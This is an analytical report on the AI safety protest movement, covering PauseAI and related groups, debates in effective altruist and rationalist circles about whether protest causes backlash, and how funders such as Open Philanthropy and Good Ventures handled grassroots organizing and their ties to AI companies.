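| Extreme tactics lowered support for climate policies (*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*) | French public | Occupation, transport blockade, damage | Moderate for Stop AI with the public; poor for lawful marches |
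| Protests had no direct impact on attitudes or Green support (Streyczek) | German public | Road blockades, paint | Weak, since opinions on climate are more settled |
| Moderate groups' income rose as militancy grew (Haines) | Donors to American civil rights groups | Mixed, from sit-ins to Black Power | Weak, since donors are not officials |
| Campaigns with armed flanks were smaller (Chenoweth and Schock) | Populations living under the governments or occupiers opposed | Armed violence | Very poor for any current AI protest group |

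## What arguments against protest were made in effective altruist and rationalist circles?

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and quantitative reasoning to look for the best ways to do good. It directed people and money into AI safety early. The rationalists are an overlapping community that grew around the forum LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on how to think more accurately.

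Both communities were divided over protest. In his 2025 post *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety research group Redwood Research, warned that activism can make people's thinking sloppier. But he also called radical activism "very promising" and said that it was popular on LessWrong. Michael Dickens, the effective altruist who reviewed the evidence on protests, donated to PauseAI US. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a survey from about 2024 in which 17 prominent AI safety experts named the field's mistakes. Excessive insularity was among their main complaints.

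Only some of the objections to protest were predictions of a negative radical flank effect. Others were that a protest movement would achieve little, mislead people or be unpleasant, which could all be true even if no insider group lost access to decision-makers.

### Looking like a crank cause

*Don't associate AI safety with activism*, a short 2024 LessWrong post, predicts that AI safety will suffer guilt by association with activists in general. It argues that people increasingly expect activists to damage artworks, block roads and lie about their opponents. The post concedes that PauseAI does none of this and calls its members "good, thoughtful people". But it claims that PauseAI's slogans and pickets make it look like groups that do these things, so funding PauseAI reduces public trust in AI safety.

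The post offers no evidence, and one reader found it too shallow to change their mind. Its argument also fits poorly with the German experiments in which ordinary demonstrations raised sympathy for the climate movement.

Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that few people outside a small expert audience know the arguments for AI safety, so a visible movement would shape how everyone else understands it. He also argues that opponents would blame policy organizations for the movement's worst statements. He accepts that radicals can help moderates when people see the two as clearly separate, but doubts that people would see them that way if the same donors funded both.

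As a precedent, he cites the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist donor whom a jury convicted of fraud. AI safety's reputation suffered, although most people in the field had nothing to do with the fraud. But Bankman-Fried was a donor, not a protester, so the example also shows that insider groups can lose credibility through their own connections.

On LessWrong, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US answered similar worries by saying that critics were projecting their own reactions onto the public. She argued that most people would not look at a PauseAI rally and think of the Unabomber, who killed people with mail bombs in a campaign against technology. She admitted there was no great dataset on the question but remained confident in her view.

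A PauseAI volunteer suggested that doubters hand out flyers on a busy street and record the reactions. They predicted that passers-by would be most suspicious if they thought the flyers promoted AI, and that a quarter to a half of people would be open to the idea of extinction risk. But people who stop to talk to a volunteer are probably more sympathetic than average, and few of them are officials.

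In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) questions whether respectability matters so much with officials either. Alfour designed ControlAI's campaign to tell legislators directly about extinction risk. He argues that most legislators have never heard of this risk, while policy groups act as if officials had heard the case and needed persuading. This is a good argument for being frank with officials, but a weaker one for marches, which ControlAI doesn't organize.

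### Would paid organizing look fake?

Leicht also worries about astroturfing, passing off a paid campaign as spontaneous. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to remove a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht attributes the vote to public opposition that the senators believed was genuine, voiced by figures such as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Senator Marsha Blackburn. If AI safety donors had already been building a movement on the populist right, he argues, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed the opposition as paid for. PauseAI also campaigned against the moratorium, and Leicht thinks it avoided this accusation only because Bannon's effort was so much larger.

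This argument predicts a backlash that doesn't depend on radicalism, because officials could dismiss even a polite movement if they thought a foundation had invented it.

John Sherman, who runs a media project on AI risk, objected that a mass movement needs large numbers of people, and that people trust their neighbours more than experts. Leicht replied that he welcomed public engagement and opposed only strategic efforts to build it. He said that if the public was as ready to act as Sherman believed, nobody needed to build a movement.

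Sherman's career shows why policy groups are nervous. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization, hired him to lead its public engagement and parted ways with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Transformer reports that he regretted the wording and said he had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down.

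Still, Leicht's reply assumes that concerned people will contact politicians without help. In the discussion of PauseAI's *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (2026), a PauseAI Australia volunteer said a politician's staff member had told them that no constituent had ever raised AI, although surveys showed that about four-fifths of people were concerned about its negative effects. The volunteer had spent about six hours writing a first email. PauseAI Australia now shares sample emails and can send an experienced member to a newcomer's first meeting.

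This kind of help makes existing opinions visible without inventing them. Even in Leicht's example, opposition to the moratorium reached the Senate through well-known people who organized and amplified it.

### Would protest make AI safety partisan?

*The current AI strategic landscape*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that "we're in a lot of trouble" if AI safety becomes a contest between left and right, and says this is almost inevitably happening. The writer, who had spent a lifetime campaigning for economic equality and lower emissions, thinks such contests move too slowly for AI. If protests made AI safety more partisan and insider groups lost access to one party as a result, that would be a negative radical flank effect.

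People other than protesters might also make the issue partisan. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* compares AI risk to an asteroid heading for Earth. If someone who warns about the asteroid also keeps commenting on zoning, listeners wonder how real the asteroid is and begin to treat it as another political cause. The post takes its examples from the Twitter accounts of leading AI safety figures. Mikhail Samin, a critic of PauseAI who runs his own AI safety organization, said in 2024 that Open Philanthropy also risked increasing polarization.

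Felix de Simone of PauseAI US shares the fear of polarization. He told Transformer that climate change had become polarized in the United States and that AI campaigners had to avoid this "at all costs". His group accepts anyone who supports its proposals, whatever their reasons, and tries to keep its message bipartisan, but it can't control which party takes up the issue.

Insider groups would not gain that control by staying quiet either. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress will address AI one way or another and that organized constituencies will shape the result. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which PauseAI counts among the insiders, hosted the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026, and a Republican official could read as much into that meeting as into a march.

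Polarization also has to be weighed against what a large movement can achieve. In the forum thread *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a commenter replying to Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, imagines AI safety building broad coalitions, as environmentalism did. Environmentalism is now a partisan issue in America, but the commenter points to its influence on national legislation and the hundreds of billions of dollars that have gone into clean technology.

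### First impressions and early demands

One LessWrong commenter feared that small protests would lead most people to first see extinction risk as the obsession of "crazy fringe protestors", and that better arguments would then fail to persuade them. Another compared this to inoculation, in which a weak dose makes someone resistant to a stronger one. The second commenter thought any such effect would be modest, but also doubted that small protests did much good. He had joined large German protests over internet freedom and a railway station, and these had not grown out of months of small ones. He guessed that a protest movement that fails to grow for many months is unlikely to start growing later.

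If what people had seen of the protesters made them resist think tanks' arguments, that would be a negative flank effect. The doubt about growth is only about effectiveness.

Elmore replied that large protests almost always depend on earlier organizing, even if they look spontaneous. Another participant pointed out that the region around the railway station had a long history of environmental protest. They added that Germany's existing environmental movement helped bring out huge crowds after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, while almost nothing happened in some other countries. PauseAI similarly argues for organizing early, because an AI disaster might create only a brief opportunity for political action.

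At the time of this exchange, Elmore said that attendance at the San Francisco protests had stayed at about 25 to 40. Marches there drew hundreds in 2026, so the movement did grow after a long period of flat attendance. The early protests may not have caused that growth, because a different group organized the 2026 marches and AI had become much more prominent. Turnout in the hundreds is also weak evidence about whether the protests had put everyone else off.

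Some effective altruists worried that even a popular demand for a pause could come too early. Carl Shulman, a researcher whose opinion they often cite, argued that a pause would do more good later, when AI was closer to being dangerous, and that a voluntary pause now might use up the opportunity. He was more favourable to a binding agreement among the great powers, which is close to what PauseAI wants. Elmore thought nobody could time a demand so precisely. "To get a pause at any time you have to start asking now," she wrote, and she expected the idea to gain support as people got used to it.

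Elmore is right that treaties take years to build and that people rarely support a proposal they have never heard of. Shulman's point still applies to any campaign that would count a short voluntary pause as a victory.

### Would other causes take over?

Leicht predicts that a popular movement would stop serving AI safety even if it grew. People join a movement for its demands and often feel betrayed if the leaders change them, but useful AI policy has to change with the technology. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would have had an unworkable demand by 2025. Leaders would struggle to defend a new demand because they couldn't measure a fall in the risk of extinction, whereas road safety campaigners can count deaths to help justify moving from seat belts to speed limits. More popular grievances about jobs or the environment would gradually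 displace AI safety as the movement's focus.

This objection is about effectiveness, since a movement could campaign for something useless even if insider groups kept all their contacts. Leicht would prefer narrow groups with their own constituencies, such as Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

One participant in the discussion of PauseAI's 2026 post relayed a warning from a private group chat that skilled politicians tend to take control of popular anger that amateurs have stirred up. The Interstate Commerce Commission, for example, was supposed to restrain American railway companies but arguably ended up helping them suppress competition. AI companies might likewise obtain a treaty exemption for their own "safety research" and shut out everyone else. That participant still favoured campaigning for a stop, and another argued that even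 this outcome would involve less of a race than no regulation.

In its reply, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, PauseAI acknowledged that crowds without a clear demand, such as Occupy Wall Street, are easy to misdirect. Its defences are a single demand backed by careful policy drafting, decisions shared between leaders and local groups, and training that prepares members for industry attempts to win them over. As an example, a director of PauseAI Australia described raising another volunteer's idea for ethical investment guidelines at a meeting of national chapters. Within minutes, a representative with experience in climate campaigns warned that industry could exploit the guidelines, and gave examples from greenwashing.

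A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated in the same discussion that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. He said the group works to refocus its message to politicians and journalists on extinction. Another reader said PauseAI's British members seemed to do this less.

The London march of February 2026 brought together people with different causes, as Leicht had expected. According to Transformer, protesters often raised data centres and water use, and a musician suggested allowing only "legitimate" uses of AI. One speaker, who had won a class action against Apple, barely mentioned AI. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI told the crowd that people with very different concerns had all concluded that AI should slow down. PauseAI was still demanding a pause, so the other causes had not taken over.

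Social Change Lab sees more promise in a broad movement. Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) argue in *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?* that movements may suit AI particularly well because it develops quickly and unpredictably and affects so many parts of life. Rogers told Transformer that climate groups can use very different tactics because they all want to slow and reverse warming. She was unsure whether AI groups could agree on a shared goal, so much of Leicht's objection remains unanswered. Social Change Lab also has a stake in the question, because it asks donors in *How to mobilize people on AI risk* to pay for research on which messages work.

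Concrete grievances can help a movement grow, but it is easy to overstate what they have achieved. In January 2020, police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man from Detroit, because of facial recognition software. Social Change Lab wrote in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that activists rallied around him and forced cities such as San Francisco to ban the technology, but San Francisco had already passed its ban in May 2019.

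### Accuracy, honesty and tone

Samin made the most specific complaints about honesty. In a 2024 discussion of Dickens's donations, he wrote that PauseAI probably did more harm than good, especially PauseAI US, and accused it of being willing to deceive people. He disclosed that he was looking for donors for his own organization.

Samin said, for example, that PauseAI's website had claimed bad actors would more likely than not use AI to shut down the internet and cause society to collapse. He argued that anyone who knew some cybersecurity would dismiss this and then dismiss everything else they heard about AI risk. That would be a negative flank effect, because more careful groups would find it harder to be heard. Samin added that PauseAI Global's leaders had changed the text after he spoke to them, though he doubted they had a reliable way to catch such errors.

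His other example was a protest at OpenAI in February 2024. PauseAI US had objected to OpenAI's work with the Pentagon. Samin said this work consisted only of open-source cybersecurity tools and talks about preventing suicide among veterans. Some participants told him they felt deceived when they learned this.

Elmore said she had made a mistake and had not meant to mislead anyone. Her press release had confused OpenAI's charter, its founding statement of principles, with its usage policy, which OpenAI had changed. She corrected the materials she could find, added a note about the error and told protesters in their group chat. She kept the demand about military work and promised that an employee would check future statements.

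Dickens read the exchange before he donated. He agreed that protests should not carry misleading messages, but he did not think this case was especially serious or that Elmore had meant to deceive. The exchange slightly lowered his opinion of PauseAI US but did not change his ranking of charities. One corrected press release is weak evidence that slogans generally make activists dishonest, though it shows how easily a small group can get a technical story wrong.

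Other complaints were mostly about taste. One effective altruist said PauseAI protesters called AI executives evil. When someone asked for evidence, he found a video of them chanting that AI companies "suck" and that two chief executives were reckless, and he admitted he might have misremembered. He still thought the chants were juvenile. Another participant considered "reckless" tame for a protest chant. The word is also much closer to PauseAI's argument than "evil" is.

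*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* argues that activism encourages hostility because dramatic stories about enemies attract attention. Its public example is a tweet by Yudkowsky, and many of its other observations come from private conversations, so readers can't tell how common the problem is among protesters. Hostility could make company staff less willing to talk to insider groups, but disliking angry chants doesn't show that this has happened.

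Elmore said on a podcast that PauseAI US's protests were often very small because people who really understood AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

### Do moderates think more clearly?

Shlegeris's argument also concerns accuracy, but it focuses on how activism affects activists. *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* defines radicals as people who advocate burdensome restrictions on AI, and moderates as people who look for easy safety measures that companies might adopt. Moderates mostly talk to company staff who know a lot about AI and push back on flimsy arguments. Moderates also make specific requests and can see whether anyone acts on them.

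Radicals have to win the attention of officials and members of the public who know much less about AI. Shlegeris thinks this rewards confidence and catchy claims, and gives radicals fewer chances to discover that they are wrong. He acknowledges that moderates can become too friendly to the AI companies, and that those who work at one are at greater risk of bias. He also says the moderates' clearer thinking isn't a strong reason to believe their strategy is right.

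Yudkowsky replied that moderates had made some very bad forecasts. He cited an Open Philanthropy forecast with a median date of around 2050 for human-level AI, and a report by Joseph Carlsmith that estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5%. He thought moderates believed these numbers because they sounded reasonable to their colleagues. Yudkowsky had misdescribed one of Carlsmith's estimates, and he accepted a correction from Shlegeris and another reader.

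Another reader noticed that Yudkowsky was criticizing moderate beliefs, while Shlegeris was defending moderate strategies. Someone can hold alarming beliefs and still negotiate small changes with a company. Social pressure can distort both moderate and activist work, since moderates may flatter the engineers they meet and activists may flatter their supporters.

A machine learning engineer who had left his career to volunteer for PauseAI disputed that activists ignore the details. He said a recent campaign was about specific testing commitments that Google DeepMind had broken, and that the organizers had considered how the company's staff would feel. But he conceded that he struggled to have two-way conversations with people at the leading companies. This supports Shlegeris's claim about access to informed critics, but it does not show that protests caused anyone else to lose that access.

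### The case for quiet work

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, argued in 2025 that dozens of people working behind the scenes for years had produced most concrete progress. His examples included the network of government AI safety institutes, companies' safety policies, export controls on chips, and the draft code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. He thought public argument was a small part of the work, perhaps necessary but far from sufficient.

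Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI grants, wrote that people who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone should make their case "loudly and repeatedly", because a lack of political will was the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. He was speaking for himself and about public argument in general, so his remarks are not an endorsement of protest.

Supporters of protest usually reply that policies won without public pressure are easily reversed. Biden's executive order on AI was revoked soon after he left office, and by late 2025, Transformer reported, the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its AI Act. An organized public might have made these reversals politically riskier, though nobody can show that it would have prevented them.

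PauseAI's version of this reply is that policy experts supply proposals but voters create the demand for them. It says a pause would need a visible public mandate, political will in several major governments and the ability to act when a crisis creates an opportunity, and it offers to work on all three. It leaves two other requirements, elite agreement and a technical framework for enforcing the treaty, mostly to experts and policy organizations, so on this account Muehlhauser's quiet workers are as necessary as protesters.

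Quiet work is hard for outsiders to judge because much of it is confidential. In another discussion, someone compared AI policy to a professional football match and PauseAI to an amateur who wanders onto the pitch. A critic answered that the professionals had no strikers and many were colluding with the other team. A reply called this "just completely false" and added, "Sorry I can't say more."

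## Did fear of backlash keep AI safety money away from organizing?

Pause groups have been short of money since they began, but it is harder to show that fear of backlash was the reason. Funders seldom explain refusals in public, and no large funder seems to have said that it turned down a pause group to protect anyone's reputation. Most of the evidence about motives comes from arguments between donors, grantmakers and disappointed applicants on the Effective Altruism Forum.

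### What the pause groups had to spend

PauseAI Global's total of less than $600,000 covers three years of work in more than 15 countries. In June 2026 it said its money would last until October. It needed $300,000 a year just to keep its executive team and hold two training conferences. With about $1 million a year, it would hire more organizers, a policy director and a fundraiser, so that it would never again be "one grant away from closing".

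PauseAI received one of its grants from the Future of Life Institute. It announced the grant in September 2025, without giving the amount, and advertised four paid jobs, including leading its British and French chapters.

PauseAI Global did not close in October. Formosa Deportiva described it that month as a confederation of groups in 17 countries, with Fournes still in charge. It is unclear whether a new donor gave money or PauseAI Global made its existing funds last longer. Longterm Wiki's *PauseAI* puts donations to its Dutch foundation at €715,000 by the end of 2025, more than it says it had spent by the following summer, so it may have had some savings.

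The national groups had even less. PauseAI UK cost about £100,000 a year, according to Joseph Miller, and PauseAI Global had paid for all of it. But PauseAI Global wanted national groups to start raising their own money, and *One Year of PauseAI UK* warned that PauseAI Global's support would end in June 2026. PauseAI UK was still operating in November, when it led a march. PauseAI Australia told the funding site Manifund that it had seven regular volunteers, paid its own costs and had never received a grant.

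PauseAI US was somewhat better off. Elmore started as a lone organizer with donations of about $400 to $10,000 from individuals and a grant from the Lightspeed programme, as she recalled in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*. PauseAI US had revenue of $288,319 in 2024, according to its tax filing as cited by Longterm Wiki. For 2026, Elmore planned a budget of $440,000 for a staff of three and hoped to raise $1 million. She named the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among her funders. The Future of Life Institute's grant notice, *PauseAI US* (2026), lists $200,000 for raising public awareness and building community engagement, which would cover almost half of the $440,000 budget.

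When a forum reader described PauseAI US as having trouble raising money, Elmore disagreed, saying it was doing well for such a young organization and probably had a healthier mix of donors than most effective altruist charities. At least two established AI safety funders paid for organizing despite any fear of backlash.

These are still tiny sums for the field. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group in Washington, wrote in 2025 that donors had already allocated hundreds of millions of dollars to AI safety. If the total was only $200 million, PauseAI Global's three years of spending would equal 0.3% of it. The Future of Life Institute, one of PauseAI Global's funders, could have afforded to give much more. It received $45.2 million in contributions in 2025, and its *2024 FLI Audited Financials* lists $7.3 million in grants to charities in 2024.

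Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls grassroots groups "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety and says they need more money within weeks, not months. Gates founded one such group, Humans in Control, so knows the problem well but is not neutral.

### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several areas it had supported through Open Philanthropy, including research on the moral status of digital minds and projects connected with the rationalist community. Many forum readers saw this as an attempt to protect Good Ventures' reputation.

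Moskovitz joined the discussion and wrote that he thought "reputational risks" was too narrow a description of why Good Ventures had cut some areas. Its money had once felt almost infinite, and it had assumed that its other resources were infinite too. It now wanted to save more of those other resources for AI safety, and had cut areas where it had little conviction and expected the most pain. He couldn't know every grantee, but he felt responsible for them, "reputationally or otherwise". Good Ventures had first tried to avoid only the grants that would cause trouble, but he couldn't predict which ones would.

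He also said he would rather give up some potential good than continue, even if the work had positive expected value. On that reasoning, Good Ventures could refuse a protest group even if it expected the group to do more good than harm. A distant donor also can't control a march. But Moskovitz was not discussing protest, and he wanted to put more effort into AI safety, so the idea that he would have treated a pause group the same way is a guess.

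One reader doubted that bad press explained the cuts, because nearly all recent bad press about effective altruism concerned areas Good Ventures was keeping, such as AI risk. Moskovitz expected that criticism to continue, but replied that he came from the "less is less" school of public relations, in which a donor who funds fewer controversial things gets less criticism. Reputation was one of his reasons, but Good Ventures was willing to take criticism for work it believed in strongly.

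Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, called the new policy a blacklist of "methods, associations or conclusions". Lightcone could no longer get grants from Good Ventures, so he had a stake in the argument. He later argued that Good Ventures' preferences also distorted Open Philanthropy's judgement. He expected Open Philanthropy's staff to misjudge projects on which Good Ventures had strong opinions about reputation, because they had to avoid repeated disagreements with their main donor.

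If Habryka is right, fear of backlash could lower a pause group's rating without anyone at Open Philanthropy mentioning reputation. But a grantmaker who honestly thought protest ineffective would give the group the same low rating, so the ratings alone can't confirm Habryka's theory.

Habryka estimated that Good Ventures provided about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy said this was wrong, including for his own AI governance team. Open Philanthropy advised more than 20 other donors and had directed tens of millions of dollars of their money in the past year, some of it to organizations that Good Ventures had stopped funding. Habryka accepted that Good Ventures' share might be much lower in AI governance, but noted that Muehlhauser himself had said the other donors rejected most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations.

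A pause group that Good Ventures would not fund therefore had another way to get money, but not an easy one, because Open Philanthropy's staff still had to think the group was worth recommending.

### What a refusal reveals about its reason

In late 2024 Muehlhauser warned people against guessing Open Philanthropy's reasons for declining to fund someone. He wrote that the decision "says nothing about why" and that most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. Sometimes, he said, his team liked a project but thought another funder suited it better, or had other priorities that quarter.

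He did give one general reason that is relevant to pause groups. Because Open Philanthropy was very unsure how large the risks from AI were and what would reduce them, it had put most of its AI money into training people and into research, "rather than work that advocates for specific interventions". A pause is a specific intervention, so by this reasoning a pause group would have struggled to get a grant even if it never held a protest.

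Muehlhauser also said that AI companies were creating enormous risks and that his grantees criticized them too rarely. This is evidence against a general fear of upsetting the companies, although he was defending his own employer.

Elmore, by contrast, says Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for refusing to explore a pause, as a policy or as something to campaign for. She later decided that its staff had lied to her and were serving Anthropic's interests. That would be a conflict of interest rather than fear of backlash. But in the same discussion, she also wrote that effective altruists mostly dismiss a pause because they think supporting one would damage their reputation with the AI industry and their access to it.

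This second claim does describe fear of backlash. But Elmore was inferring other people's motives after a painful break with their community, and she gave only one side of a private conversation. Another participant saw a more ordinary disagreement about how the public would receive a pause movement, how much safety work people could do inside the companies, and how likely a catastrophe was. A third pointed out that funders who didn't make a grant could have strongly opposed it, nearly made it, or been anywhere in between.

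Not everyone in effective altruism shared the reluctance. In the forum's 2024 donation election, in which readers vote on how to divide a pot of money, PauseAI US ranked very well but narrowly missed a share. Some readers then donated to it directly. Elmore thought the hostility came mainly from the movement's professional core in the San Francisco Bay Area, which has far more influence over large grants than forum voters do.

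### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy tried to persuade Congress by meeting with staffers and offering them draft laws. It did not block doors or march on AI companies, but it still ran short of money in 2025, and Green-Lowe published the rejections he had received.

In its email, Open Philanthropy praised the group's thinking on policy but said the group's likely impact did not clear an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) organizations. These are American nonprofits that can lobby much more freely than charities, but their donors can't deduct their gifts. Open Philanthropy gave the tax treatment as one reason for the high bar and "heightened sensitivities" as another. It also expressed doubts about the group's political skills and lobbying record.

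The closest thing to a worry about reputation in any of these letters is the phrase "heightened sensitivities," which refers to lobbying. It could reflect a recent problem in Washington. A forum commenter who worked in government relations said that opponents had drawn attention to the donors behind AI safety groups, which made federal policy work riskier for any well-known donor. The commenter didn't know whether this had influenced the Center for AI Policy's funders.

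The other refusals had little to do with respectability:

- Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, said it had found more promising projects than its donors could pay for.
- The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection. One of its managers later told Green-Lowe that he worried the group was blurring the message about extinction to gain influence.
- Another manager there, who had worked at the Center for AI Policy, thought political advocacy in general was unpromising.
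- One adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund wrote that they weren't a Washington insider and had mainly deferred to "DC people".

The Long-Term Future Fund manager complained that the group might be too eager to please officials, which is almost the opposite of a fear of radicals. The adviser's comment, though, suggests how such a fear could spread. If the people funders consult in Washington disliked protesters, a pause group could lose a grant even if the funder had no opinion about protest. But the comment was about a lobbying group, and the adviser didn't say what the contacts had objected to.

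A general reluctance to fund politics would explain the troubles of both the Center for AI Policy and the pause groups. Green-Lowe thought this reluctance came from the grantmakers' own careers, and he suspected they felt more comfortable with work that resembled their own. By his count, American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and the main grantmaking teams had four academic-style thinkers for every person with a background in political advocacy. His explanation doesn't depend on fear of backlash, but his counts depend on how he classified people, and he was explaining why his own group had lost out.

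He also complained that the rejections contained no scores or benchmarks. But funders were evidently vague with researchers as well as advocates, so their vagueness does not necessarily indicate a hidden motive. Apart Research, a research organization, had also struggled to learn why Open Philanthropy was not giving it more money.

### Other reasons to turn down a pause group

Some grantmakers may have expected protest to achieve little. When they were first deciding whether to fund pause groups, those groups drew small crowds and had few results to show. PauseAI Global could not count how many people took part in its email campaigns until 2026, when it introduced a tool called Activoice. A sceptical funder in 2024 could have turned the group down without worrying about anyone's reputation.

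Much of the research that the same funders supported had just as little hard evidence of results. Green-Lowe argued that nobody could tell whether a typical paper on AI governance had made a catastrophe less likely. A lack of measurable results therefore poorly explains why funders chose papers over protests, unless they already had some reason to trust papers more.

Even a small doubt could decide whether an applicant got a grant. At the Long-Term Future Fund, managers score each application from −5 to +5 and fund it if the average meets a threshold, which used to be between 2.0 and 2.5 but later rose to 2.9. An application averaging 2.7 would have been funded under the old threshold but not the new one. A manager who scored an application slightly lower because of possible backlash could also have decided the result, and the applicant would never have known.

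Doubts about particular organizations also played a part. Until December 2025, about 20 people shared the leadership of PauseAI Global, and different members attended different meetings, which would make many funders hesitate. When PauseAI Global asked for money in 2026, it mentioned PauseAI US only briefly. One reader held the association with PauseAI US against it, replying that nobody could evaluate PauseAI Global without understanding what PauseAI US had done, and asked for more candour.

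Legal limits explain less than they might seem to. US law limits how much lobbying charities can do, and PauseAI US has complained that many charitable funds exclude political groups. But PauseAI US has a charity as well as a separate political arm, and much organizing is not lobbying. Open Philanthropy's email to the Center for AI Policy listed building grassroots support among the things that "could be done at a standard nonprofit".

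Funders may also have had too few good applicants. Muehlhauser wrote that his team had looked for years for conservative groups working on AI policy, and that the shortage was of promising projects, not money. Something similar could have been true of organizing in 2023, when PauseAI had just started. It is a weaker explanation for later years, when several pause groups had published budgets and were asking for help.

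Habryka replied to Muehlhauser that people are less likely to start an organization if they think the field's largest donor will never fund it. The same applies to protest groups, so a shortage of applicants may be partly a result of the donor's preferences.

By 2026 some AI safety donors were willing to pay for visible politics. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that AI safety political action committees, which raise money to influence elections, had become major funders before that year's midterms. The industry's committee had started with more than $100 million but reported no new donations in the latest quarter. This counts against the idea that AI safety donors always avoid public fights. But protests give donors less control, because a donor can approve an election advertisement before anyone sees it but can't approve in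 advance what a crowd will do.

Worry about reputation probably did make Good Ventures less likely to pay for protest, since Moskovitz himself described that kind of caution. It probably affected total funding for organizing less than it seems, because Open Philanthropy already preferred research to advocacy and set a high bar for political groups. There is hardly any evidence that smaller funders had the same fear, and two of them paid for organizing.

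### Small protests and thin funding

Elmore complained that effective altruists "wouldn't come to protests" and that they then cited the low attendance as a reason to dismiss a pause. Withholding money can have the same effect. A group that can't pay an organizer has nobody to call new volunteers or plan events, so few people turn up. Funders see a small crowd, conclude that the public isn't interested, and don't fund the group, so it still has no organizer the following year.

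This could happen even if nobody feared backlash. It also means that a brief period of fear could have lasting effects, because it would keep the group's protests small, and funders would later see their size as a separate reason not to fund the group.

PauseAI Global believes it is in this position. In June 2026 it said that about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer and that newcomers were arriving faster than it could take them in, although some chapters had room. Its French chapter had more than 100 paying members, paid its own staff and had started ten local groups since December. Protests in London grew from dozens of people to hundreds after the Future of Life Institute's grant.

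None of this is conclusive. PauseAI was asking for money when it made these claims, and it chose to describe its most successful chapter. Pull the Plug helped organize the larger London march, and AI was in the news much more by then.

There are also signs that demand for protest is low. Only about 150 people attended a rally outside OpenAI in November 2026, according to zougla.gr's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026), a Greek report based on the news agency AFP. Stop the AI Race had called the rally, along with others in about 20 cities, before a meeting of the American and Chinese presidents. It came after months of alarming news about AI and a surge in volunteers for PauseAI. Many people who worry about AI, or even sign up to volunteer, may not want to join a protest.

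Both explanations can be partly true, but they predict different things:

| Event | If groups lack organizers | If few people want to protest |
|---|---|---|
| A group hires its first organizer | Turnout and active membership rise | Both hardly change |
| Many new volunteers sign up | They drift away because nobody contacts them | Organizers contact them, but few take part |
| AI causes a public scare | Protests grow most where a group has staff | Protests stay small even where a group has staff |
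| A grant ends and an organizer leaves | Turnout falls | Turnout stays about the same |

The records of existing groups can't show whether paid organizers make a difference, because donors tend to support chapters that are already growing. To test this, a funder could list 20 cities that have a few volunteers but no paid organizer, choose ten at random and pay for an organizer in each for a year. It could then compare turnout, active members and meetings with politicians between the two sets of cities. With so few cities, the comparison would detect only a large effect, but PauseAI predicts one. If each organizer cost £50,000, half of PauseAI UK's annual budget, the experiment would cost £500,000, roughly what PauseAI Global says it spent in its first three years.

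## Did funders' ties to AI companies affect their decisions on protest?

Open Philanthropy refused to explore a pause in 2023, and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US attributes this to its staff's loyalties rather than to fear of backlash. She says they "serve Anthropic's interests" and "want Anthropic to win". Open Philanthropy's donors and leaders did have financial and family ties to Anthropic, but it is much harder to show that those ties changed a decision about protest.

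A funder's ties to AI companies can show that it had a conflict of interest without showing that it was biased. Someone has a conflict of interest when their private interests could sway a decision they make on behalf of others. A judge whose sister is on trial has one, even if the judge would reach the same verdict about a stranger. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* also includes conflicts that are only perceived.

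### Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy's ties to the leading AI companies began in 2017, when Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit through their foundation (Forbes India, *Change agents*). Neither they nor the foundation owns a stake in OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy with them, joined OpenAI's board as part of the deal and served until 2021, Fortune (2025) reports. His wife, Daniela Amodei, worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic.

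Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, when it raised $124 million. Karnofsky's tie to the company was closer. In 2023 he confirmed on the Effective Altruism Forum that his wife was Anthropic's president and that she had made a legally non-binding pledge to give 80% of her shares in it to charity. He said he often began meetings by disclosing the conflict, and that he might only advise on AI safety standards or stay out of that work.

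By February 2025 Anthropic had hired him. When the company prepared to go public in late 2026, his wife's disclosed holding included his own stock options and restricted stock, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Another Open Philanthropy employee left for Anthropic and announced the move on LessWrong.

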